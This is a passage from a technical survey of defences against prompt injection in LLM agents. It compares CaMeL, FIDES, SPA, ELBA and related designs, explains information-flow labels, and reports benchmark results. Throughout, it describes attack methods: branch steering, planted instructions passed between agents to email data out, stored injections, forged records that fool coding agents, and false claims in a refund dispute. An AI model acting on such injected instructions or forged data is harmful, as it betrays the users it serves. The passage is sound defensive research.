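CaMeL's programs can react to outside data, as long as the privileged model wrote the possible reactions beforehand. For example, a program could use the quarantined model to classify a supplier's email as an invoice, a payment reminder or something else, and then record the invoice, look up the payment's status or pass the email to a clerk. The sender cannot add a fourth reaction but can choose among the three by hiding an instruction in the email or by lying.

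Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice to steer an agent that operates a computer screen. Policies still apply within each branch, but they may allow a call that is normally acceptable but wrong in the circumstances. If the program had a branch that cancelled an order, a false email could trigger it. Developers therefore need to consider what each branch would do if the answer that selected it were false.

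For some tasks, the planner cannot write the branches in advance. Willison's 2023 proposal begins with a request to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email. Opaque variables work here because the program can copy the items into the list without the privileged model knowing what they are. A request to carry out the items would fail, because the privileged model cannot choose the tools without reading the email. One item might call for a meeting and another for a refund.

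Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide online and follow it. The guide determines the commands, so whoever wrote it controls what the agent does. The writer doesn't need to hide an instruction in it, since the user asked the agent to follow the guide.

Foerster and colleagues consider tasks whose steps come from untrusted data a fundamental limit of the two-model design. The limit also applies to the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which plans one step at a time with the data hidden. A developer could try to get around it with a fixed program that repeatedly asks the quarantined model which tool to use next. But an attacker who controlled that model would then control the agent, apart from any calls the policies blocked. CaMeL's guarantee is useful only if the program lets untrusted data determine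 few of the agent's actions.

### When information is missing

If the meeting notes do not contain Bob's address, the quarantined model can report this in a Boolean field, and the program can respond if the privileged model wrote a branch for that case, perhaps one that searches the user's contacts. But the quarantined model cannot send the privileged model a message saying that the address is in last month's agenda, because that message would be free text, which an attacker could have written.

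*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) includes a program that handles missing information this way. The user wants to know which sensors on a cooling unit could help explain an overheating compressor. One specialist agent lists the unit's sensors and another identifies the relevant ones. If the second agent returns an error, the program sends it a simpler query that does not use the list. A quarantined call then returns a Boolean that the program can test, indicating whether the results contain enough information, and a text answer for the user that must name anything missing.

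If the program has no suitable branch, it fails or gives an incomplete answer. CaMeL can try again with a new program, although repeated failures may reveal something about the hidden data. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. An ordinary agent could have added the step. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models on an industrial benchmark, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

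The program may also fail to detect missing data. In several runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The program requesting the data had already been written without a check for this, so it could continue with the wrong figures. A program can prevent some of these errors by requiring the machine's number and the dates in separate typed fields and comparing them with the request.

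Planning without seeing tool results also requires better documentation. An ordinary agent can inspect a tool's result to work out its structure, but CaMeL's privileged model must write code to parse the result without having seen an example. Developers must therefore describe the format of every tool's output. AgentDojo's tool descriptions lacked this information, so CaMeL's designers had to add it for their evaluation.

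### Passing a value to another agent

A value stops being opaque when a program pastes it into another model's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this happens when one agent delegates work to others. They built a system of three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends notifications. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack summary of all job applicants. An attacker had planted text in the database with an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

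The first two agents ran the same programs as they would have without the attack. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into a request for the notification agent to send it. That agent's privileged model treated the whole text as its user's request, read the planted instruction and wrote a program that included an extra email to the attacker. Each agent followed its own program, but the untrusted summary became part of a trusted request when it was passed to the notification agent.

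Multi-CaMeL gives every request between agents two parts. One is a message containing instructions, which the interpreter rejects if it depends on any tool's output. The other holds all other values as opaque variables that keep their tags. The orchestrator can ask the notification agent to send "the provided content" to "the recipient" without revealing either to its privileged model.

The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each suite's tools among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed in advance, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

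These tests also ran CaMeL with no policies, so nothing would have stopped an attacker from changing the recipient of an email that was already in the plan. Almost every attack still failed, probably because most of the benchmark's attacks need an extra tool call. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well CaMeL's policies handle an attack like the one on Bob's address.

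## How can labels control where data goes?

CaMeL records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and developers use those records in a separate policy for each tool. A simpler scheme gives every piece of data a label with a few fixed levels and applies the same rules to all tools. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces this technique, called information-flow control, to the 1970s, when Bell and LaPadula set out rules for keeping secrets from people without clearance, and Biba matching rules for keeping unreliable data away from actions that need reliable data.

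### Labels and how they combine

A label has two parts, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity records how far the data is trusted, and two levels, trusted and untrusted, are often enough. Confidentiality records who may read the data. It can also have two levels, public and secret, but a list of permitted readers is more precise.

When a program or model makes something new from several inputs, the result takes the most restrictive label of its inputs. One untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted, and a person may read the result only if they may read every input. If *i* stands for integrity and *R* for the set of readers, the rule is

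(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂),

where trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. The symbol ⊔, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both inputs. Researchers call an ordered set of labels with this property a lattice. Some pairs of labels have no order between them. Trusted secret data and untrusted public data are restricted in different ways, for example, and their join is untrusted and secret.

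Suppose a clerk asks the accounts-payable agent to compare the prices in a supplier's email with a confidential list of what the company pays other suppliers. The labels could be:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | The supplier, the clerk |
| Price list | Trusted | The clerk, the purchasing manager |
| Agent's summary of both | Untrusted | The clerk |

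*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes two policies that address most of the risks. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and its arguments come from trusted data, so the summary cannot trigger a payment. The second allows the agent to send data only to recipients who are all permitted to read it, so the agent cannot email the summary to the supplier. Neither policy depends on what the email says, so more persuasive wording does not help an attacker.

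Under the second policy alone, an injected instruction could still make the agent send messages, but only to people already allowed to read their contents. The first policy alone would stop an injected instruction from sending the price list to someone new, but would let the clerk do so deliberately. For tools that send data, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires each call to pass at least one of the two tests, and the summary fails both.

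Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who wants those figures. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send the reply to Marco on its own. It could send the reply if Priya had copied Marco into her email.

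The rule can be stricter than people expect. In the accounts-payable case, the purchasing manager may not receive the summary either, because the supplier's email went only to the clerk.

### Why one label for the whole context blocks too much

The simplest way to add labels to an agent is to keep one label for the model's entire context. Anything in the context can influence what the model writes, and ordinary code cannot determine which parts did. The safe choice is therefore to give each tool call the combined label of everything the model has read.

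The label on an agent's context never becomes less restrictive during a run, so it can block legitimate actions, a problem security engineers call over-tainting. Once the accounts-payable agent opens the week's first invoice, its context is labeled untrusted and it can't make any more payments, even for an invoice that staff approved last week. If it then opens the price list, it can no longer email suppliers.

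The FIDES researchers at Microsoft used GPT-4o on AgentDojo to measure how adding labels and policies to an otherwise ordinary agent affects its utility. Utility fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in the banking suite and from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack suite. It did not fall in the travel suite, where many tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they leak nothing confidential.

One remedy, from Siddiqui and colleagues, is to look for the part of the context that influenced an answer, then have the model write the answer again from that part alone. The new answer needs only that part's label. FIDES instead keeps most of the restricted data out of the context.

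### How FIDES works

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) chooses one tool call at a time, like an ordinary agent. Its program attaches labels to messages, tool calls, arguments and results. Each field of a structured result can have its own label. The system prompt and the user's request are normally labeled trusted and public.

When a tool returns a result, the program compares each field's label with the context's label and shows the model any field that would leave the context's label unchanged. It stores every other field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the model can see the trusted dates and amounts but not the subject lines, which outsiders may have written. Willison's original Dual LLM pattern would have hidden the whole list.

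When the model passes a variable to a tool, the content keeps its own label, so a policy can treat each argument differently. For a tool that sends messages, the policy could require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message.

To find out what a variable contains, the model can inspect it, which adds the content and its label to the context. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable. If the question comes with a schema, the new variable's label also records the answer's type, so a policy can restrict a Boolean less than free text.

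For example, a user might ask the agent to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the program hides their text in a variable.
2. The quarantined model reads them and returns a Boolean that indicates whether anyone has asked for a meeting.
3. The planning model inspects the Boolean.
4. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
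5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

A malicious email could produce a false meeting with the wrong guests, but it could not give the planning model any instructions.

### Which tasks FIDES can complete

How well this works depends on how much the agent has to learn from outside data. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of tool-call sequences, each with a final answer, that complete a task when the agent's environment contains data *d*. FIDES's designers call a task data-independent if

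⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers all the data the task might involve. In other words, at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. They also separate the data-independent tasks that need a quarantined model from those that don't, and sorted AgentDojo's tasks accordingly:

| Kind of task | Example | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent | Forward three emails | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
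| Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Summarise three emails and send the summary | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | Create an event only if an email asks for one | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

With a perfect model, FIDES should complete every data-independent task without reading anything untrusted. It can complete a data-dependent task if the planner needs only a Boolean or a choice from a fixed list. Many banking tasks require more, because the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policies correctly block the payment.

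The main experiment used GPT-4o and AgentDojo's standard attack, in a version that names the tools the attacker wants the agent to call. The utility figures come from runs without attacks, and the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand:

| Version | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
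| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding data was not enough by itself, because the model could still inspect a malicious text and act on it. Under the same policies, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model.

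Some of the lost utility came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names or not using the quarantined model when it should have. In the travel suite, replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised FIDES's utility from 41% to 68%.

The agent also completed some tasks in odd ways because it could see only part of the data. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if a recent transaction looks suspicious. The agent could see the amounts but not the subject lines, so it judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The decision used only trusted fields, so it broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as complete.

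The zero attack rate depends on correct labels, which were easy to obtain in the experiment because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has to label its fields without knowing where attackers will write. The experiment also left out typed answers from the quarantined model, so it does not show how well the method in the meeting example works.

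FIDES does not tell the model which policies apply, so the model sometimes inspects a variable unnecessarily and FIDES then blocks its next call. Kolluri and colleagues addressed this with Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the policies and the current label. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the content and which tools it will call afterwards. With o3-mini and no human approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for an agent with one label for its whole context.

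### What the planner may see in FIDES and CaMeL

The model in FIDES receives the trusted parts of each result before it chooses the next call, whereas CaMeL's privileged model receives no results. If the supplier table shows that a supplier's account is closed, for instance, FIDES can change its plan without a branch written in advance.

FIDES can also read untrusted text in full, but it then loses access to consequential tools for the rest of the run. This suits a task that doesn't need those tools after the reading, such as answering a clerk's question about a long complaint.

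CaMeL can express rules that fixed levels cannot, such as requiring that a bank account come from the supplier table. An integrity label records only that the account is trusted. But as Girrens and Wang point out, CaMeL's protection depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly and completely.

### Labels in Microsoft's software

FIDES is available to developers as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) that the toolkit includes FIDES from version 1.3.0. According to Microsoft's documentation, the feature works only in Python so far, and a .NET version is planned.

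The framework has two integrity levels and three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity, which covers personal data and passwords. A developer can prevent a tool from running in an untrusted context and set the highest confidentiality level it accepts. By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables. Three levels are simpler to manage than lists of readers, but they cannot allow one supplier to see a price while hiding it from another.

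Unlabelled data needs a default label. The announcement in May described unlabelled tools as trusted and public, while the current documentation lists their output as untrusted and public by default. The newer default is safer against injection, but if a developer forgets to label a tool that returns salaries, the framework still treats the salaries as public.

Microsoft has also worked with its subsidiary GitHub on experimental labels in Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. GitHub's Model Context Protocol server, which gives agents access to code and bug reports, can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds needs a person's approval to post publicly, which stops it from leaking private code because of instructions in a malicious public bug report. Treating everything in a private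 repository as trusted is risky, though, because employees may paste customers' messages into private bug reports.

Other servers do not label their data yet. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels, including lists of permitted readers, to these servers' results, but someone must write a labelling function and a policy for each tool. Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's server. Microsoft plans to propose a common label format to the Model Context Protocol community.

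### SPA and data from earlier requests

FIDES tracks labels within a single run, but many agents keep results for later. Labels must stay with stored data to protect confidentiality as well as integrity. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes an assistant that serves a whole research group. The assistant learns one scientist's methods for unpublished crystallography experiments and saves them in shared notes. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the assistant may reveal those methods because the notes don't record who is allowed to read them.

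SPA, published by Girrens and Wang in August 2026, addresses stored data directly. In its opening example, an agent fetches an invoice on Monday and saves its details, including an attacker's bank account number and injected instructions. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The saved instructions are a stored injection that could change the agent's plan, and the saved account number could misdirect the payment even if the plan is sound.

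SPA handles each request in five steps:

1. The planning model receives the request, a list of tools and a description of each stored result, but no stored contents.
2. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list.
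3. Ordinary code works out the label of every value in the plan and compares it with what each tool accepts.
4. If a tool call breaks a policy, SPA rejects the whole plan before any tool has run.
5. Otherwise SPA runs the plan and stores each result with its label, which returns whenever a later plan retrieves the result.

The planning model writes the descriptions of stored results before it can see any outside data, so an attacker cannot hide instructions in them. SPA also doesn't tell the model why a plan failed or let it try again, so the model can't get past the checks by repeatedly revising a plan.

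A step inside a branch also takes on the label of the condition that selected the branch. If a plan pays a trusted account only when an invoice is marked urgent, whether the payment happens still depends on the invoice's sender. SPA therefore treats the payment as untrusted and rejects the plan if the payment tool requires trusted input. This prevents branch steering for tools with that requirement.

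On Tuesday, the saved account number is still untrusted, so SPA blocks it from a general payment tool. The company could still let the narrow tool `pay_approved_invoice` accept untrusted invoice numbers.

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so Girrens and Wang built a version called AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. A later request depends on something the agent found earlier, and the attacker's text is present from the start. They tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model:

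| Version of SPA | Utility, one request | Attack success, one request | Utility, several requests | Attack success, several requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| With label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Without label checks, stored contents visible to the planner | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |

The 0.2% is two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. When a needed result was in storage, the agent with label checks retrieved it 89.9% of the time, so hiding the contents rarely stopped the planner from finding it.

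The label checks rejected about half of all plans in this test, usually because a plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input. They had little measurable benefit because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly every attack. Even showing the stored contents to the planner raised the attack success rate only to 0.6%, which suggests that the standard attack is a poor test of instructions that are stored during one request and take effect in a later one. Girrens and Wang acknowledge this and call for attacks designed for stored data, including false values such as Monday's bank account.

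They also suggest recovering some utility through separate labels for each field, separate requirements for each argument, and endorsement after an explicit check. FIDES already has the first two. SPA applies one requirement to all of a tool's arguments, so a single untrusted argument is enough to make the plan fail.

### Checking an agent's programs with types

Some programming languages can enforce such rules through their type systems, which reject unsafe programs before they run. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) built ELBA, whose agents write programs in Haskell. Haskell's types also record effects such as writing a file. One ELBA agent compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from an approved database. Only the function that queries the database can create a value of the type "trusted entry", and the function that saves entries accepts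 no other type, so a program that tries to save an invented entry fails the type check. Odersky and colleagues use Scala's types in a similar way. To control information flow, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that also checks labels while the program runs. An ELBA agent can read a result and then write its next program under the same restrictions, so it does not have to plan everything in advance. On AgentDojo's Slack suite, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with both systems' policies in force. To simulate the worst case, Zhou and colleagues replaced a sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's text whenever it read an injection. Without policies, 16–42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 2,940 runs, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

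## What do these designs guarantee, and where do the guarantees stop?

A company that buys an agent "protected against prompt injection" could be getting any of four guarantees, which people often run together:

- Untrusted data cannot change which tools the agent runs.
- Untrusted data cannot change protected arguments, such as the account that receives a payment.
- Secrets cannot reach people who may not read them.
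- The agent's judgement is correct, for instance when it decides whether a complaint is justified.

Ordinary code can check a tool call, so a design can support the claims about tools, arguments and secrets. Judgement happens inside the model, and none of the designs guarantees it:

| Design | Which tools run | Protected arguments | Secrets | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, including the Dual LLM pattern | Yes | No | No | No |
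| Typed handoff | Attackers have influence only through permitted values | Attackers have influence only through permitted values | No | No |
| Narrow tools | No | Yes, if the application supplies the value | Partly | No |
| Progent | As far as the policy goes | As far as the policy goes | Partly | No |
| CaMeL with policies | Yes, except for the choice among planned branches | Yes | Yes, except through side channels | No |
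| FIDES with policies | Yes, for consequential tools | Yes | Only against direct copying | No |

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing its rules about instructions and data flow, but find that neither CaMeL nor Progent protects judgement. They also require that tools do only what their descriptions say, which most designs assume.

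### Noninterference

The strictest version of these claims is noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted input does not change the protected output. Imagine two runs of the accounts-payable agent that differ only in the text of one invoice. If the payee's account is protected, both runs must pay into the same account. Let *A*(*t*, *u*) be the protected part of what the agent does with trusted input *t* and untrusted input *u*. Noninterference requires

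*A*(*t*, *u*) = *A*(*t*, *u*′)

for every *u* and *u*′. Because a model's replies vary at random, both sides are sets of probabilities, and these have to match. The definition also works for secrets. If only the confidential price list changes, the emails that suppliers receive must stay the same.

Noninterference limits an outsider's influence on the agent but does not guarantee that the agent does its job well. For example, an agent that always pays the wrong supplier satisfies noninterference as long as the mistake does not depend on the invoice.

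Some researchers consider noninterference too strict for language models. *GIF* (2026) argues that any word in a model's context may slightly affect every later word, so it proposes measuring how strongly each passage affects the output. FIDES enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy. This prevents the agent from copying secret data to the wrong place, but an observer may still learn something about the data by seeing which tools the agent runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* explains that full noninterference would in practice ban every publicly visible tool call after the agent has read a secret.

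### The LLMbda calculus

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of noninterference for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. A program in this language can send a prompt to a model, receive the reply, make a temporary copy of the conversation and clear a conversation. Every value and every conversation has a label. A reply, including any code in it, takes on the label of the conversation that produced it. If the conversation contains a supplier's email, the model can still write code to make a payment, but that code is labelled untrusted, so a check in the payment tool stops it.

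To read the email safely, a program can copy the conversation, clear the copy, ask the model about the email there, and discard the copy. The main conversation stays trusted, although the answer is untrusted. Developers can create a quarantined model this way wherever they need one, without building the whole system around two models.

The theorem makes one allowance. Untrusted data may affect whether a program finishes, for example by causing a check to stop it. Let *μ* and *ν* give the probability of each protected output in two runs that differ only in untrusted data. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall, *s*, is the probability that the program never delivers a result. It follows from the theorem that

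½ Σ |*μ* − *ν*| ≤ ½ (*s*(*μ*) + *s*(*ν*)),

where the sum covers all protected outputs. If each run has a 10% chance of not finishing, the left side is at most 0.1. If both runs always finish, their probabilities are identical.

The proof uses an imaginary third run that replaces every step involving untrusted data with an empty value, so the run is the same whichever version of the data the attacker chooses. It also produces each protected output at least as often as either real run does. Its probabilities are therefore an upper bound on both *μ* and *ν*, which limits how far apart they can be.

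Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. They also used Lean to write the program that runs the agents, so the theorems apply to the software that calls the model. But they assume that all tools and data sources are part of the program, whereas a company's payment system is separate software.

A program can also endorse a value, which removes the protection against that value influencing actions. A second theorem shows that secrets stay protected regardless of what the attacker writes or the program endorses. Releasing a secret requires a separate decision, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls declassification.

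### The assumptions

All these guarantees depend on correct labels. If a ticket description enters the system labelled as trusted, it will pass every check. The software also has to keep labels attached. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that CaMeL's normal mode lost labels when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, so outsiders' values passed policies that should have blocked them. They reported this to CaMeL's designers as a bug. Garby and colleagues found a related fault, where inserting an untrusted value into a fixed piece of text made it count as trusted.

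The user's request must also be trustworthy, because an email pasted into it can put an outsider's instructions in the plan. Noninterference would still formally hold, since the pasted text is labeled trusted. FIDES also trusts tool descriptions, so it does not cover the malicious ones that ACE handles.

Every consequential action must also pass through the check, a requirement called complete mediation. Narisetty and colleagues trace it to the 1970s, when security engineers called for a "reference monitor" that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. EchoLeak succeeded because displaying an answer could send data out. A tool's hidden behaviour can also escape the check. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that placed more than 1,000 malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent platform, to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A policy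 can allow or block a call to such an add-on but cannot control what its code then does.

Finally, the guarantees depend on someone writing correct policies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that data flows which CaMeL permits individually may be harmful in combination. For example, one policy might let an agent copy prices into a support ticket, and another might let suppliers read their tickets. If the ticket system does not keep the data's labels, one supplier could then see another's prices.

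### CaMeL with and without its policies

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in their language and compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking suite. Ordinary agents often correct their code after an error, which lets outside data influence the next version. Randori instead tests and revises its program on artificial data until it works, before running it on the real data. The program may endorse values, but the model must write those endorsements before it receives any outside data.

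The suite has 16 user tasks and nine attacks, and the researchers ran every combination three times. Some attacked runs of CaMeL did not finish, so its totals are smaller:

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | Not tested | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
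| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 1 of 240 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Policies stopped every attack on CaMeL but roughly halved its utility. The tests included so few tasks that the margins of error are about ±19 to 27 percentage points. Randori's higher utility also can't be compared directly with CaMeL's, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

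Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of task and attack by whether the attack requires a tool call that the user's task would never include. In 97 pairs it does, so planning before reading is usually enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, the attacker could succeed by changing an argument in a planned call. Even without policies, CaMeL resisted the attack in 279 of 282 runs on these harder pairs, which is further evidence that the standard attacks only weakly test whether a design protects arguments.

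Without policies, CaMeL also let through two attacks from the easier group. In both, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model had written a loop that could run any tool the file named, so whoever controlled the file could choose the tools.

### Tasks that ask the agent to follow a document

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment according to a text file. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's program had endorsed the file's contents because it could not make the payment otherwise. Without the endorsement, Randori blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked the genuine bill.

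The CaMeL paper reports the same kind of failure and considers it outside its threat model. CaMeL's other failure came from quoting a hotel review, as did the only failure in Odersky and colleagues' tests. The FIDES paper excludes that attack from the scope of its policies. Garby and colleagues conclude that four independent systems fail to stop the same attacks, and that this marks a limit of information-flow defences. The overlap is looser than that suggests, because no single attack appears in all four sets of results. Still, a label records only where a text came from, so it can't show whether a bill is genuine or a quotation is misleading.

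It is debatable whether paying according to the altered file breaks a rule. Qu and colleagues treat a document's instructions as authorised if the user explicitly told the agent to follow the document, but only within the scope the user intended. A company can make that scope explicit, for example by letting the file determine which approved invoice to pay but not which account to pay. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks that must act on untrusted content the deepest open problem in this area, because nobody has a principled way to tell which of them can be made secure.

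### False data in the right format

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described an attack they call agent data injection, which needs no instructions. The attacker's text imitates data that the agent has reason to trust, such as a sender's name or the record of an earlier tool call. For example, an email's body might contain what looks like a second email, from the finance manager. A conventional parser would treat all of it as the body of the first email, but a language model interprets punctuation less strictly and may take the imitation for a separate message, even if it is inexact.

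When the data was in JSON format, this attack succeeded against six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases. It also worked on three real products, the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which treated a stranger's comment as advice from a project's maintainer. All three companies have acknowledged the reports.

The researchers then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2:

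| Defence | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that reviews the agent's actions | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | 40.7% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% |

Ordinary instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with no defence and at most 0.7% with any of these defences, so a test that used only those attacks would have found almost no failures. Separating the two models does not prevent data injection because the quarantined model reads the false record and returns a false value. Strict mode blocked every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. The lost labels affected normal mode, so its result does not show how well that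 mode would work once the problem is fixed.

Random codes help because an attacker cannot guess what a genuine field name looks like. They fail when the agent processes a whole list, since it may add a fake transaction to a total without checking the field name. For details such as an email's sender, developers can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program read the field instead of a model.

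False claims can succeed without imitating a record. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which a customer, supplier or other participant tampers with a task already under way. In one, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to base the refund on the order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims in the evidence that company policy adds $175 for repairs.

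Averaged over five models, attacks like this succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with Progent. Progent made little difference because it has to permit the refund tool, which the task requires, and the correct amount becomes known only during the run. CaMeL reduced the rate to 1.3%, but it completed only 13.3% of tasks without an attack, compared with 95.3% for the undefended agent. Its low attack rate is therefore probably due in part to issuing few refunds at all. A narrow refund tool that takes the amount from the order record would prevent this attack without blocking legitimate refunds.

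Detection worked better against commands than against false facts. With a filter that removes suspicious passages, direct demands succeeded 2.4% of the time and false statements about the current situation succeeded 12.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore define an attack by whether the source has authority over the subject of its claim, much as Louck and colleagues use an author's standing. A buyer has no authority over refund policy, so any claim the buyer makes about it is an attack, however it is worded. If the user asks only why the buyer wants a refund, the buyer is the right source, and a lie would be misinformation rather than an attack. The agent can usually detect misinformation only with independent evidence.

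### Manipulated judgement

Some tasks require an agent to weigh outsiders' text as evidence, so isolating the text would make the task impossible. Qu and colleagues propose a standard for such decisions. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision on request *q* after reading data *d*, and let *δ* be added text that should make no difference. The agent's judgement is sound in their sense if

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

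for every such *δ*, where *d* ⊕ *δ* is the data with the text added. In their example, an agent reviews a research paper in which the author has written that leading experts consider it the best work in the field. If this raises the score, the agent has failed the standard without making a single forbidden tool call.

The equation resembles noninterference but is much harder to enforce. A label can record that an outsider wrote the paper, but someone still has to decide which sentences are evidence and which are flattery. The standard also doesn't rule out ordinary errors, since an agent that gives every paper the same bad review would meet it.

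### Text that misleads people

Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent misleading text. Such text matters most when a person has to approve an action, because many designs rely on human approval in doubtful cases.

The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked asked for permission before running the attacker's command, but they justified the request with the model's own mistaken reasoning, as though a maintainer had recommended the command. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, asked for permission to click an element without saying which one. AlignmentCheck sent 14 of the 108 attacks to a person for review, but for 13 of them it gave a reason unrelated to the attack.

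An approval screen would be safer if ordinary code displayed the payee, the amount and the source of each value, because the clerk could then check the request against the company's records without relying on the model's explanation.

### Side channels

A side channel reveals a secret through something other than the data an agent sends. Suppose the accounts-payable agent pays early only when the company's bank balance is above a certain level. The payment contains nothing confidential, but the supplier can learn something about the balance from its date. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes similar leaks by web-browsing agents, whose legitimate actions can reveal private information, and finds that existing information-flow controls largely don't cover such leaks.

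A program can also leak a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL makes a variable's label more restrictive if the program changes the variable in a branch that depends on a secret. If the secret makes the program skip that branch, a public variable keeps its label, even though its unchanged value shows that the branch did not run. Garby and colleagues show that this could reveal whether a customer's balance is above a threshold. Their own language stops a program that tries to change a public conversation in a branch that depends on a secret.

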